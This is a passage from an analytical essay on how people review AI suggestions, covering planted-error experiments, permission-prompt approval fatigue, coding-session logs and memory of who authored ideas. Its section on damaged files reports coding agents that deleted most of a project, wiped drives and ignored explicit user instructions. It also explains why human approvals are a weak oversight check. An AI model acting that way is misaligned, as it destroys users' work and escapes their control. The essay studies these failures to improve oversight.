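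How long the changes last is unknown. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their own experiment was probably temporary. Daily use could strengthen the effect through repetition, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions. A suggestion can also affect a decision for longer than it affects the person who made it. If an agent's proposal leads a developer to set a 30-day session, the setting stays until someone changes it, even if the developer would choose 24 hours when asked again a month later.

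## Experiments in which the suggestion is wrong

The essay experiments measured how far suggestions moved people on questions with no agreed answer. When a suggestion can be plainly wrong, researchers can also test whether people would refuse it. The acceptance rate alone cannot show this, because people who check suggestions still accept the good ones. If 97 of an agent's 100 suggestions are good, a developer who reads them all and refuses only the three bad ones has an acceptance rate of 97%, close to the 100% of a developer who accepts them all unread.

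In ordinary work, nobody has a list of which suggestions are bad. Researchers get around this with a seeded-error test, in which they plant a suggestion they know is bad and count how many people catch it.

### What a catch or a miss means

To catch a planted error, a person has to examine the suggestion and recognize what is wrong with it. Let e be the share of people who examine it, and r the share of those people who recognize the problem. The share who catch the error is then

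c = e × r.

If 20% of developers catch an error in a suggestion, 20% could have examined the suggestion and all recognized the error, or 40% could have examined it and half recognized the error. The catch rate is therefore a minimum for the share who examined the suggestion, as long as nobody rejected it for an unrelated reason.

Some people refuse suggestions for unrelated reasons, so researchers also need to count refusals of good suggestions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one display, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the correct advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. The gap was about 12 percentage points with both displays, so the first made people more skeptical but no better at telling good advice from bad.

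To test whether developers examine session length, a company could have its agent propose 3,000 days instead of 30 and count how many developers change it. If most keep 3,000, then keeping 30 is very weak evidence that a developer wants 30. The test would reveal less about any one developer, who may have been more careful on the day they saw the 30.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

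Anthropic published a seeded-error test of permission prompts in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test concerned their approvals.

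Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, and some may have reasoned that a command could do no real damage in a test environment. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would raise the figure.

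Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is a rate for the whole group. Perhaps 13.6% of the testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps every tester read about one prompt in seven. In the first case a company could look for careful reviewers, but in the second it would have to change the conditions everyone works under.

The fall from 17% to 5% has the same limitation, because it compares different people. Fatigue or habit is a plausible explanation, but testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have approved faster than others from the start, or had tasks that produced more routine commands. Planting several commands at random points in each session would separate these explanations.

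Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low number, since it argued in the same announcement for no longer asking users to approve each action. It doesn't give the wording of the commands or say how often the testers refused harmless ones. In real use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts, so the testers probably noticed something in some cases. The experiment is good evidence that most people will approve a dangerous command in a setting like this one, but weaker evidence of how often developers would do so when working on their own projects.

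### Checking the code and still missing the fault

*scicode-lint* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning it appeared to work. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

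Many of these people did more than click "accept". Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. For example, a developer who signs in, signs out and signs in again has tested the login page, but would have to wait a month to see a 30-day session end. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In terms of the formula, e was higher than one would infer from the catch rate, and r was low.

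### Physicians who review AI drafts and diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians, who are used to answering for what they sign and might be expected to read more carefully than paid testers. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

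The study is small, with only 80 chances to catch an error, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. Still, the physicians did better than the testers who saw a dangerous command, perhaps because editing a letter requires reading it, whereas approving a command takes one keystroke.

Some errors are omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice what is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Whether omissions are harder to catch matters for the login session if the 30 days comes from a library's default setting, because the developer would have to notice that the number is missing from the code.

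*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

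Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, and both groups had the same advice in three of them. If the errors affected only the other three cases, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

Human review can also work well. In one comparison that *For the record* cites, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, possibly because a reviewer can compare such a note with what somebody said. A physician editing an AI's reply, or a developer reviewing a setting that nobody specified, has to work out what it should have been.

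### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or, with equal confidence, the tempting wrong one.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

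The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed the outcome, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Among those who could use the chatbot, accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with having no chatbot. If it affected only the questions on which people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 points, meaning that roughly one consultation in four turned a right answer into a wrong one. That is a large effect, but many of the other people who "followed" the chatbot would have been wrong anyway.

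Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar problem in five experiments with advice that was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but were correct about a third as often. Some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

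In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about science, logic and probability to test whether people learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. For each student, the model was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and the student learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student.

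On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Earlier errors made students less likely to be persuaded, but most still were, even though their ratings of how often the unreliable model was wrong were close to the truth.

Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question on which each student was unsure, and estimated that 40% would have switched answers by chance, so the model's persuasion probably doesn't account for all of the 61%. The model was also right on that question for about half the students, so some of those it persuaded were correcting a mistake. Overall, the students were no more accurate after the conversations about the fifth question than before.

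### Expertise, time, stakes and length

Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, though sometimes much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

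| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so their difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. The difference was smaller in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and people recruited online were wrong 75.5% of the time.

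In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following its faulty advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, nearly the same as the 74.6% among people without a timer. But people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. In pooled data from all three experiments, the share of people who rejected the wrong answer and found the right one was about 12 points lower under time pressure, at 6.2%. The share who rejected it and still got the question wrong was about 8 points higher, at 13.8%. A hurried developer might therefore sense that 30 days is too long but change it to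 a value that is no better.

Researchers have tested only small stakes, by paying people for correct answers. The physicians could not harm a patient, nor could the testers lose their own data. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but these experiments do not show by how much.

The effect of a suggestion's length is also uncertain, because researchers have usually changed something else along with it. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a one-line hint that named the answer, but the conversation also let the model respond to objections. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a verbose list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to AI as its output becomes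 harder to verify. These findings suggest that a developer is less likely to question a 30-day session in a long set of changes than in a one-line edit, but none of these studies tested this directly.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Shaw and Nave got the clearest improvement in their third experiment by offering some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

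Because participants received payment and feedback together, that experiment cannot show which one helped. Other experiments suggest that both help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people rewarded for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and gave more accurate answers, but they remained far less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. Jones and colleagues found that feedback was essential for learning which models to trust. Helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% when people received feedback, compared with 38% and 48% when they did not.

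Feedback is hard to give for many real decisions. The developer who keeps a 30-day session may hear nothing about it for years, or may learn of a stolen login but not that the session length made it worse.

General warnings and training did not prevent the problem. Jones and colleagues warned all participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning or the training, so these measures may still have reduced the errors somewhat.

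Changing how the AI presents its advice has mostly not helped. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays did not make people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and in *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting relevant passages made no notable difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

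A more promising idea is to have the agent list its assumptions, such as "sessions last 30 days", where the developer can see them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. That is discouraging, though the participants were checking answers to questions and knew that finding errors was part of the task. A list of assumptions might help more when a developer would otherwise never learn that the agent had made a choice.

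Planted errors can also serve as practice. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who used an AI assistant in an introductory programming course. Whenever the assistant wrote a correct solution, the software tried to replace it with a version that ran but failed at least one hidden test. Students more often fixed these planted bugs by editing the code themselves, but tended to rewrite the prompt when the assistant had misunderstood it.

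Students in the course practiced reading and repairing a model's code, but the instructors had warned them to expect mistakes, and failed tests showed them when something was wrong. The results therefore do not show how many students would have noticed the bugs on their own, or whether they checked more carefully afterward. No failed test would alert a developer to a 30-day session unless somebody had already decided how long a session should last and written a test for it.

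## Acceptance and authorship in tools people use every day

Logs of everyday work record what people did with an agent's suggestions, and researchers have to infer from them how much of the result people decided. The logs cover many more people than seeded-error tests do, working on their own projects, but unlike those tests, they don't show which suggestions were bad.

### Who wrote the lines in SWE-chat

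SWE-chat, the public dataset of coding sessions in which many "user" messages turned out to be an agent's own plans, also records who wrote the code. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford released it in April 2026. The second version, from September, contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user prompts. All the developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs sessions with coding agents, and chosen to publish the logs alongside their code.

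Like Git AI, Entire compares checkpoints to find which committed lines the agent wrote. The agent's share is

agent's lines in the commit / all lines in the commit.

Baumann and colleagues use this share to sort sessions into three coding modes. They call the last one "vibe coding", a popular name for letting an agent write the code.

| Coding mode | Agent's share of the committed code | Share of sessions |
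|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% |
| Collaborative | Between 0% and 99% | 33.9% |
| Vibe coding | More than 99% | 41.1% |

On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code, but in two-thirds of sessions they wrote almost all or almost none of it. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Some of that growth may come from new users, because the number of projects more than tripled between the two versions of the dataset.

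An agent can still influence the code considerably in a session at 0%. In human-only sessions, people used the agent to explain code, find bugs or manage Git. If a developer asks an agent how long login sessions usually last, reads "30 days" and types the number into the code, the coding session still counts as human-only.

The opposite problem arises in vibe coding, where many people who wrote none of the code still told the agent in detail what it should do. A language model sorted the users into types, and the most common type, even in vibe coding, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and gives precise corrections. This type accounted for 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions, though the figure is rough because the model agreed with human labels only 69% of the time.

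### What happened to the agents' code

Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to each line the agent wrote in the 47.7% of sessions whose lines they could match to a commit without ambiguity. They replayed the agent's edits in order, compared the file before and after each edit, and labeled every new line as the agent's. They then checked which of those lines were in the developer's commit.

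Developers mostly kept the agents' lines as they were or dropped them, and rarely edited them. Of the code agents produced, 59.4% ended up in commits. People left out about 30% and the agents overwrote about 8% themselves, leaving less than 3% that people rewrote by hand.

The 8% also contains human decisions. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents typically overwrite their own code after the user objects and tells them to do it differently. Suppose the agent sets the session length to 30 days, the developer writes "make it seven", and the agent changes the line. Line-level attribution credits the agent because it wrote both versions, although the developer chose the number.

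The 59.4% figure is probably too high for coding sessions in general, because a session in which the developer abandons everything the agent wrote produces no commit and never enters the dataset. If a fifth of all agent-written code came from such sessions, the true figure would be about 48%. Developers may also delete the agent's code and then write something similar elsewhere, which would make the figure too low, but Baumann and colleagues found that this was uncommon. In 92 of the 100 deletions they checked, the deleted code did not reappear in any form.

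The developers are also early adopters of a new tool, and they work in public. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, and none come from private company code.

### Better code or less scrutiny

Agent-written code survived more often in vibe-coding sessions (65.0%) than in collaborative ones (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign of quality, since the agents may have produced code closer to what users wanted, or users may have examined it less.

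A simple model shows why the survival rate can't separate the two. Let g be the share of the agent's lines that the developer would keep after a careful look, and m the share of the other lines that get through anyway. If developers never discard a line they would want, the survival rate is

s = g + (1 − g)m.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for each of two developers. The first gets 65 good lines and discards the other 35. The second gets 56 good lines, discards 35 of the 44 bad ones and misses nine. Both commit 65 lines. Missing about a fifth of the bad lines is enough to raise survival from the collaborative rate of 56% to the vibe-coding rate of 65%, with no improvement in the code.

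For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, on the files in each commit before and after the change. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones. This is some evidence that better quality is not why vibe-coded lines survived more often.

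This is only modest evidence of less scrutiny, because the modes may involve different kinds of work. A third of all the weaknesses were of one type, found in the settings files for automated jobs on GitHub, and a project with many such files would score badly no matter who wrote them. Weaknesses are also too rare, at about one per 2,100 vibe-coded lines, to explain a nine-point difference in survival on their own.

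The security figures also suggest that the agents' share of the code depends heavily on how one averages. All commits together had a rate of 0.13 per 1,000 lines, very close to the human-only rate. If that rate pools the lines of all three modes, vibe-coded commits supplied at most a few percent of them, although vibe coding accounts for 41.1% of sessions. A few enormous human-only commits could produce this result. For example, if the agent writes all ten lines committed in one session and the developer writes all 990 committed in another, the agent's average share across the two sessions is 50%, but it wrote only 1% of the lines.

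The survival rate was 44.3% in the first version of SWE-chat, so it rose by 15 points in five months. Agents improved over that period, but the mix of projects and tools also changed, and developers may have become less careful.

### Objections after half of the prompts

People who keep most of an agent's code may still take an active part in the work. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to what it had done in another 45.7%. They objected at roughly the same rate in all three coding modes.

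An objection is much better evidence of a human decision than an acceptance is, because the person has stated something the agent got wrong or left out. But the category also includes "this still doesn't work", which rejects a result without adding a requirement, and "actually, let's do X instead", where the user may have had a new idea. A small language model labeled the prompts and matched human judgments on whether a prompt was an objection 79% of the time, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

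An objection to one part of the output also doesn't show that the person examined the rest. A developer may send three messages about the color of the login button without opening the file that sets the session length. The agents seldom asked about such details themselves. Claude Code, for example, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what people object to. They combined the first version of SWE-chat with another collection of public logs, totaling 20,574 sessions, and had a language model find 16,118 episodes in which a developer's response revealed a problem. In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent had violated a constraint that the developer had stated. In 27.0%, it had misread what the developer wanted, and 44.1% of these misreadings involved a request that left out something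 important. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

When an agent breaks a stated rule, the log contains the person's requirement from the start, but when it misreads a vague request, the requirement is there only because the person saw the result and objected. The developer in the pagination case may not have thought about scrolling until the agent built it.

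Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in the log for just 9.3% of episodes, and in 91.5% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. The 91.5% is less striking than it looks, because they counted a problem only if the developer had objected or made a correction. The count therefore excludes cases where a developer silently deleted the agent's code or kept a 30-day session without noticing it.

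### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code has asked users to approve both single actions and whole plans. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

The gap shows that people do not accept everything the agent proposes. A plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work and covers decisions that users have opinions about. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions cluster when an agent finishes its plan, which fits this explanation. But a rejected plan isn't always a bad one, because rejecting a plan is also a convenient way to add a requirement, such as "yes, but sign people out after a week".

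Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through "reflexively". Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who are asked too often stop paying close attention. Fatigue is a reasonable explanation, and the experiment with 1,053 testers supports it, but the approval rate alone cannot prove it.

The rate also depends on which prompts people still see. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts and refuses three, a 97% approval rate. The developer then allows Claude Code to run 80 of the routine commands without asking. If the developer makes the same decisions on the remaining 20 prompts, including the three refusals, the approval rate falls to 85%. A company could therefore change its approval rate a great deal without changing how carefully people read.

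### The information in an approval

The entropy formula from the section on mathematical measures puts a limit on how much anyone can learn from these answers. If people approve a share q of requests, the average information in a yes-or-no answer is at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

For permission prompts, with q = 0.97, the two terms are about 0.04 and 0.15, so the limit is 0.19 bits. For plans, with q = 0.61, the limit is 0.96 bits, almost the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. An answer about a plan can therefore carry about five times as much information as an answer about a permission prompt. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93% for permission prompts, for which the limit was 0.37 bits, so an increase of four percentage points roughly halved the limit.

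The two answers carry very different amounts of information, which the average does not show. When users approve 97% of the time, an approval carries only 0.04 bits because it is easy to predict, while a refusal carries 5.1 bits. Refusals are therefore the first place to look for what users care about, even though there are few of them.

These are upper limits, and the real amount depends on why people refuse. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands, six of them bad, and three developers each refuse six:

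- The first refuses exactly the six bad commands. Each answer then carries an average of 0.19 bits about whether the command was bad, which is the most it can.
- The second refuses three bad commands and three good ones. The average falls to 0.05 bits.
- The third refuses six at random. The answers carry no information about which commands were bad.

All three have an approval rate of 97% and the same limit of 0.19 bits, even though the first may have read every command closely and the third may have read none.

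A low limit also doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and the limit would be about 0.01 bits. As agents get safer, approvals become less informative even if people stay just as careful. A log full of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what people wanted or noticed.

Approving a plan doesn't settle every choice in it either, despite the higher limit for plans. Suppose a plan for a login system contains 20 independent choices, each with two reasonable options. Stating a preference on all of them could take up to 20 bits, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The developer may have checked only that the plan used a particular database, then approved it without considering the 30-day session length. A typed reply can carry much more. "Fine, but seven days" shows that the developer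 considered the session length and preferred seven days to 30.

### Permissions that last

Many approvals are not counted in the 97% because the user gave them in advance. Claude Code lets users write an allow-rule, which permits a type of command from then on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created one for shell commands, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

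Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

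A lasting permission is a human decision about the agent, not about each action it later takes. If a developer allows all Python commands in March and the agent runs a script in June that changes the session length, the developer allowed that change without having had a chance to consider it.

Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any approvals. Anthropic's February 2026 report, reposted at least in part by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

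But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The version posted by CFA UK describes a shift from reviewing each action to letting Claude run and stepping in when needed. This may be better oversight, because someone who watches the work and stops it when it goes wrong exercises more judgment than someone who presses "approve" 50 times. It fails if the person isn't watching, or if the agent finishes before they notice the problem. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

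The report attributes the change to trust that built up gradually. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may only have been adjusting the tool to a preference they already had. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the beginning.

### When agents damage files

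Reports of damage show what can happen after a user grants blanket permission or answers a prompt that nobody could evaluate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password, appears in 158 of them. The rest describe demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm. The paper excludes cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

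They traced 105 of the reports partly to how people reviewed the agent's actions. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, there was a prompt, but it told the user too little. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

In the second group, more attention might not have helped, which matters for interpreting approvals. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One of the possible answers would also have let Codex use the editing command from then on without asking. In another example, the prompt displayed only `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the file `setup.py` contains, so a user could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were approving.

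A user may deliberately give an agent permission to act without intending everything it then does. One user of the Cursor editor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent, which selected the files to delete, later deleted 90% of the project.

In 38 reports, the agent ignored an explicit instruction from the user. In 28, the software dropped the instruction from the agent's working memory when it condensed a long conversation. Someone reading the full log would find the instruction and might assume the agent was still working from it.

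The study can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage. The 80 reports of automatic approval, 28% of the total, can't be compared directly with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts turned off, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small loss. The similar percentages therefore don't show that turning prompts off makes little difference. Harm that nobody notices is also largely missing from the reports. Where a report made clear when the user noticed the damage, 83% had noticed it immediately.

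Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic review has similar problems. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated classifier checked the actions. A language model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in. People with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves, which would raise the manual figure even if their reviews were useful.

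To make approvals more informative, Zhong and colleagues built a system that shows the user which files an agent has altered before the changes become permanent, so the user judges effects instead of commands. A deleted folder should be much easier to notice this way than in a line of code. The system would help less with the login session, because the list would show a changed settings file, and the developer would still have to open it and think about the value 30.

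### Shares of code, changes and tasks

Companies often publish a single percentage for how much AI contributes to their work, but they count different things. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the 75% figure in April, up from 50% the previous fall. The figure covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. The same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. A function that a person wrote with a lot of advice from a chatbot could count toward Sonar's figure but not Google's.

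In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Both this figure and the 75% can be true of the same work, because a person can steer a change that AI writes. If an agent writes all the code for 100 changes and a person directs 88 of them, AI's share of the code is 100% even though people steered 88% of the changes.

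OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents, counting the tasks that agents complete. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

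The other 54% of the shorter tasks include those the agent finished with help and those it did not finish at all, so the figure does not measure the human share. News coverage can blur this distinction. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run its models for users, but Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is introduced with the claim that they "fail 75%" of such tasks. Agents may have completed some of that 75% after a researcher stepped in. Such help is common on long tasks. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

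"Without intervention" also does not mean without human intent, since a researcher chose the task and wrote the request. The login session would count differently under each of these figures:

| Published figure | What it counts | How the login session would count |
|---|---|---|
| 75% at Google | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | Almost entirely AI-generated |
| 42% in Sonar's survey | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, by the developers' own estimate | Almost entirely AI-generated or assisted |
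| 88% at Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | Steered by a human, if typing "add login" is enough |
| 46% at OpenAI | Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | Completed unaided, if the task was that long |

Suppose the developer had noticed the 30 days and written "make it seven". The agent would still have generated almost all the code, so the first two figures would not change. But the session would clearly count as steered by a human, and the agent would no longer have completed the task unaided. A three-word human decision can therefore affect the figures based on changes and tasks, but not those based on the amount of code.

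The amount of code is also an uncertain measure of how much anyone achieved. OpenAI calls it easy to gather but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is unclear. A study of more than 700 software firms, reported in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), found that coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software the firms released. An agent that writes 500 lines where a person would have written 100 increases AI's share of the code, even if the two versions do the same thing.

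## What people remember and report about their own part

Logs do not record what the developer was thinking when they kept the 30-day session. A developer who is asked can answer accurately only if they remember where the idea came from, and even then they may have reasons not to.

### Remembering whose idea it was

In psychology, source memory means remembering where something came from. Someone may remember a joke perfectly but not who told it. According to the leading theory, people work out the source from other details of the memory, such as the setting or the effort of thinking something up. When those details are faint, people rely on how familiar or easy the idea feels, and can mistake someone else's idea for their own.

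In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory in 184 people from the US and UK. Each person got eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They gave five ideas per problem, in one to three keywords each, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had not worked on. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

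| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when they had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot. They scored 37.7%, where guessing would have scored 50%, so they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that developing an idea makes it feel self-generated. People may also have judged the source of an idea partly by who wrote the sentence, which would explain why they did better when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. The test may have encouraged this, because it showed people the sentences but not the original keywords.

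Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Of the items they recognized, people remembered the source of 39% of ideas and 62% of sentences. When they did not remember, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. People who were unsure therefore tended to credit ideas to themselves and wording to the AI, though neither tendency was very strong.

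The table also indicates how far to trust each kind of answer. Half of the ideas came from work with the chatbot. For sentences that people wrote alone, a claim to have had the idea alone was therefore right about 60% of the time:

92.4 / (92.4 + 62.3) ≈ 0.60.

When people said that the idea came from work with AI, they were right about 83% of the time:

37.7 / (37.7 + 7.6) ≈ 0.83.

These figures depend on the half-and-half split between people's ideas and the AI's. If the AI had supplied only a tenth of the ideas, people would have been right far more often when they claimed an idea as their own.

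People's confidence was little help in judging whether they had remembered an idea's source correctly. Their average confidence about the source was 80 out of 100 when they had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, and 85 when they had done everything alone. They were also hardly more confident when right than when wrong.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem for important work. Participants produced 40 short ideas in one session without knowing they would take a memory test, whereas a researcher might remember for years who thought of the key step in a proof. The records could also misattribute some ideas, because a participant's own idea would have counted as AI-assisted if they had typed it into the chatbot and copied it back.

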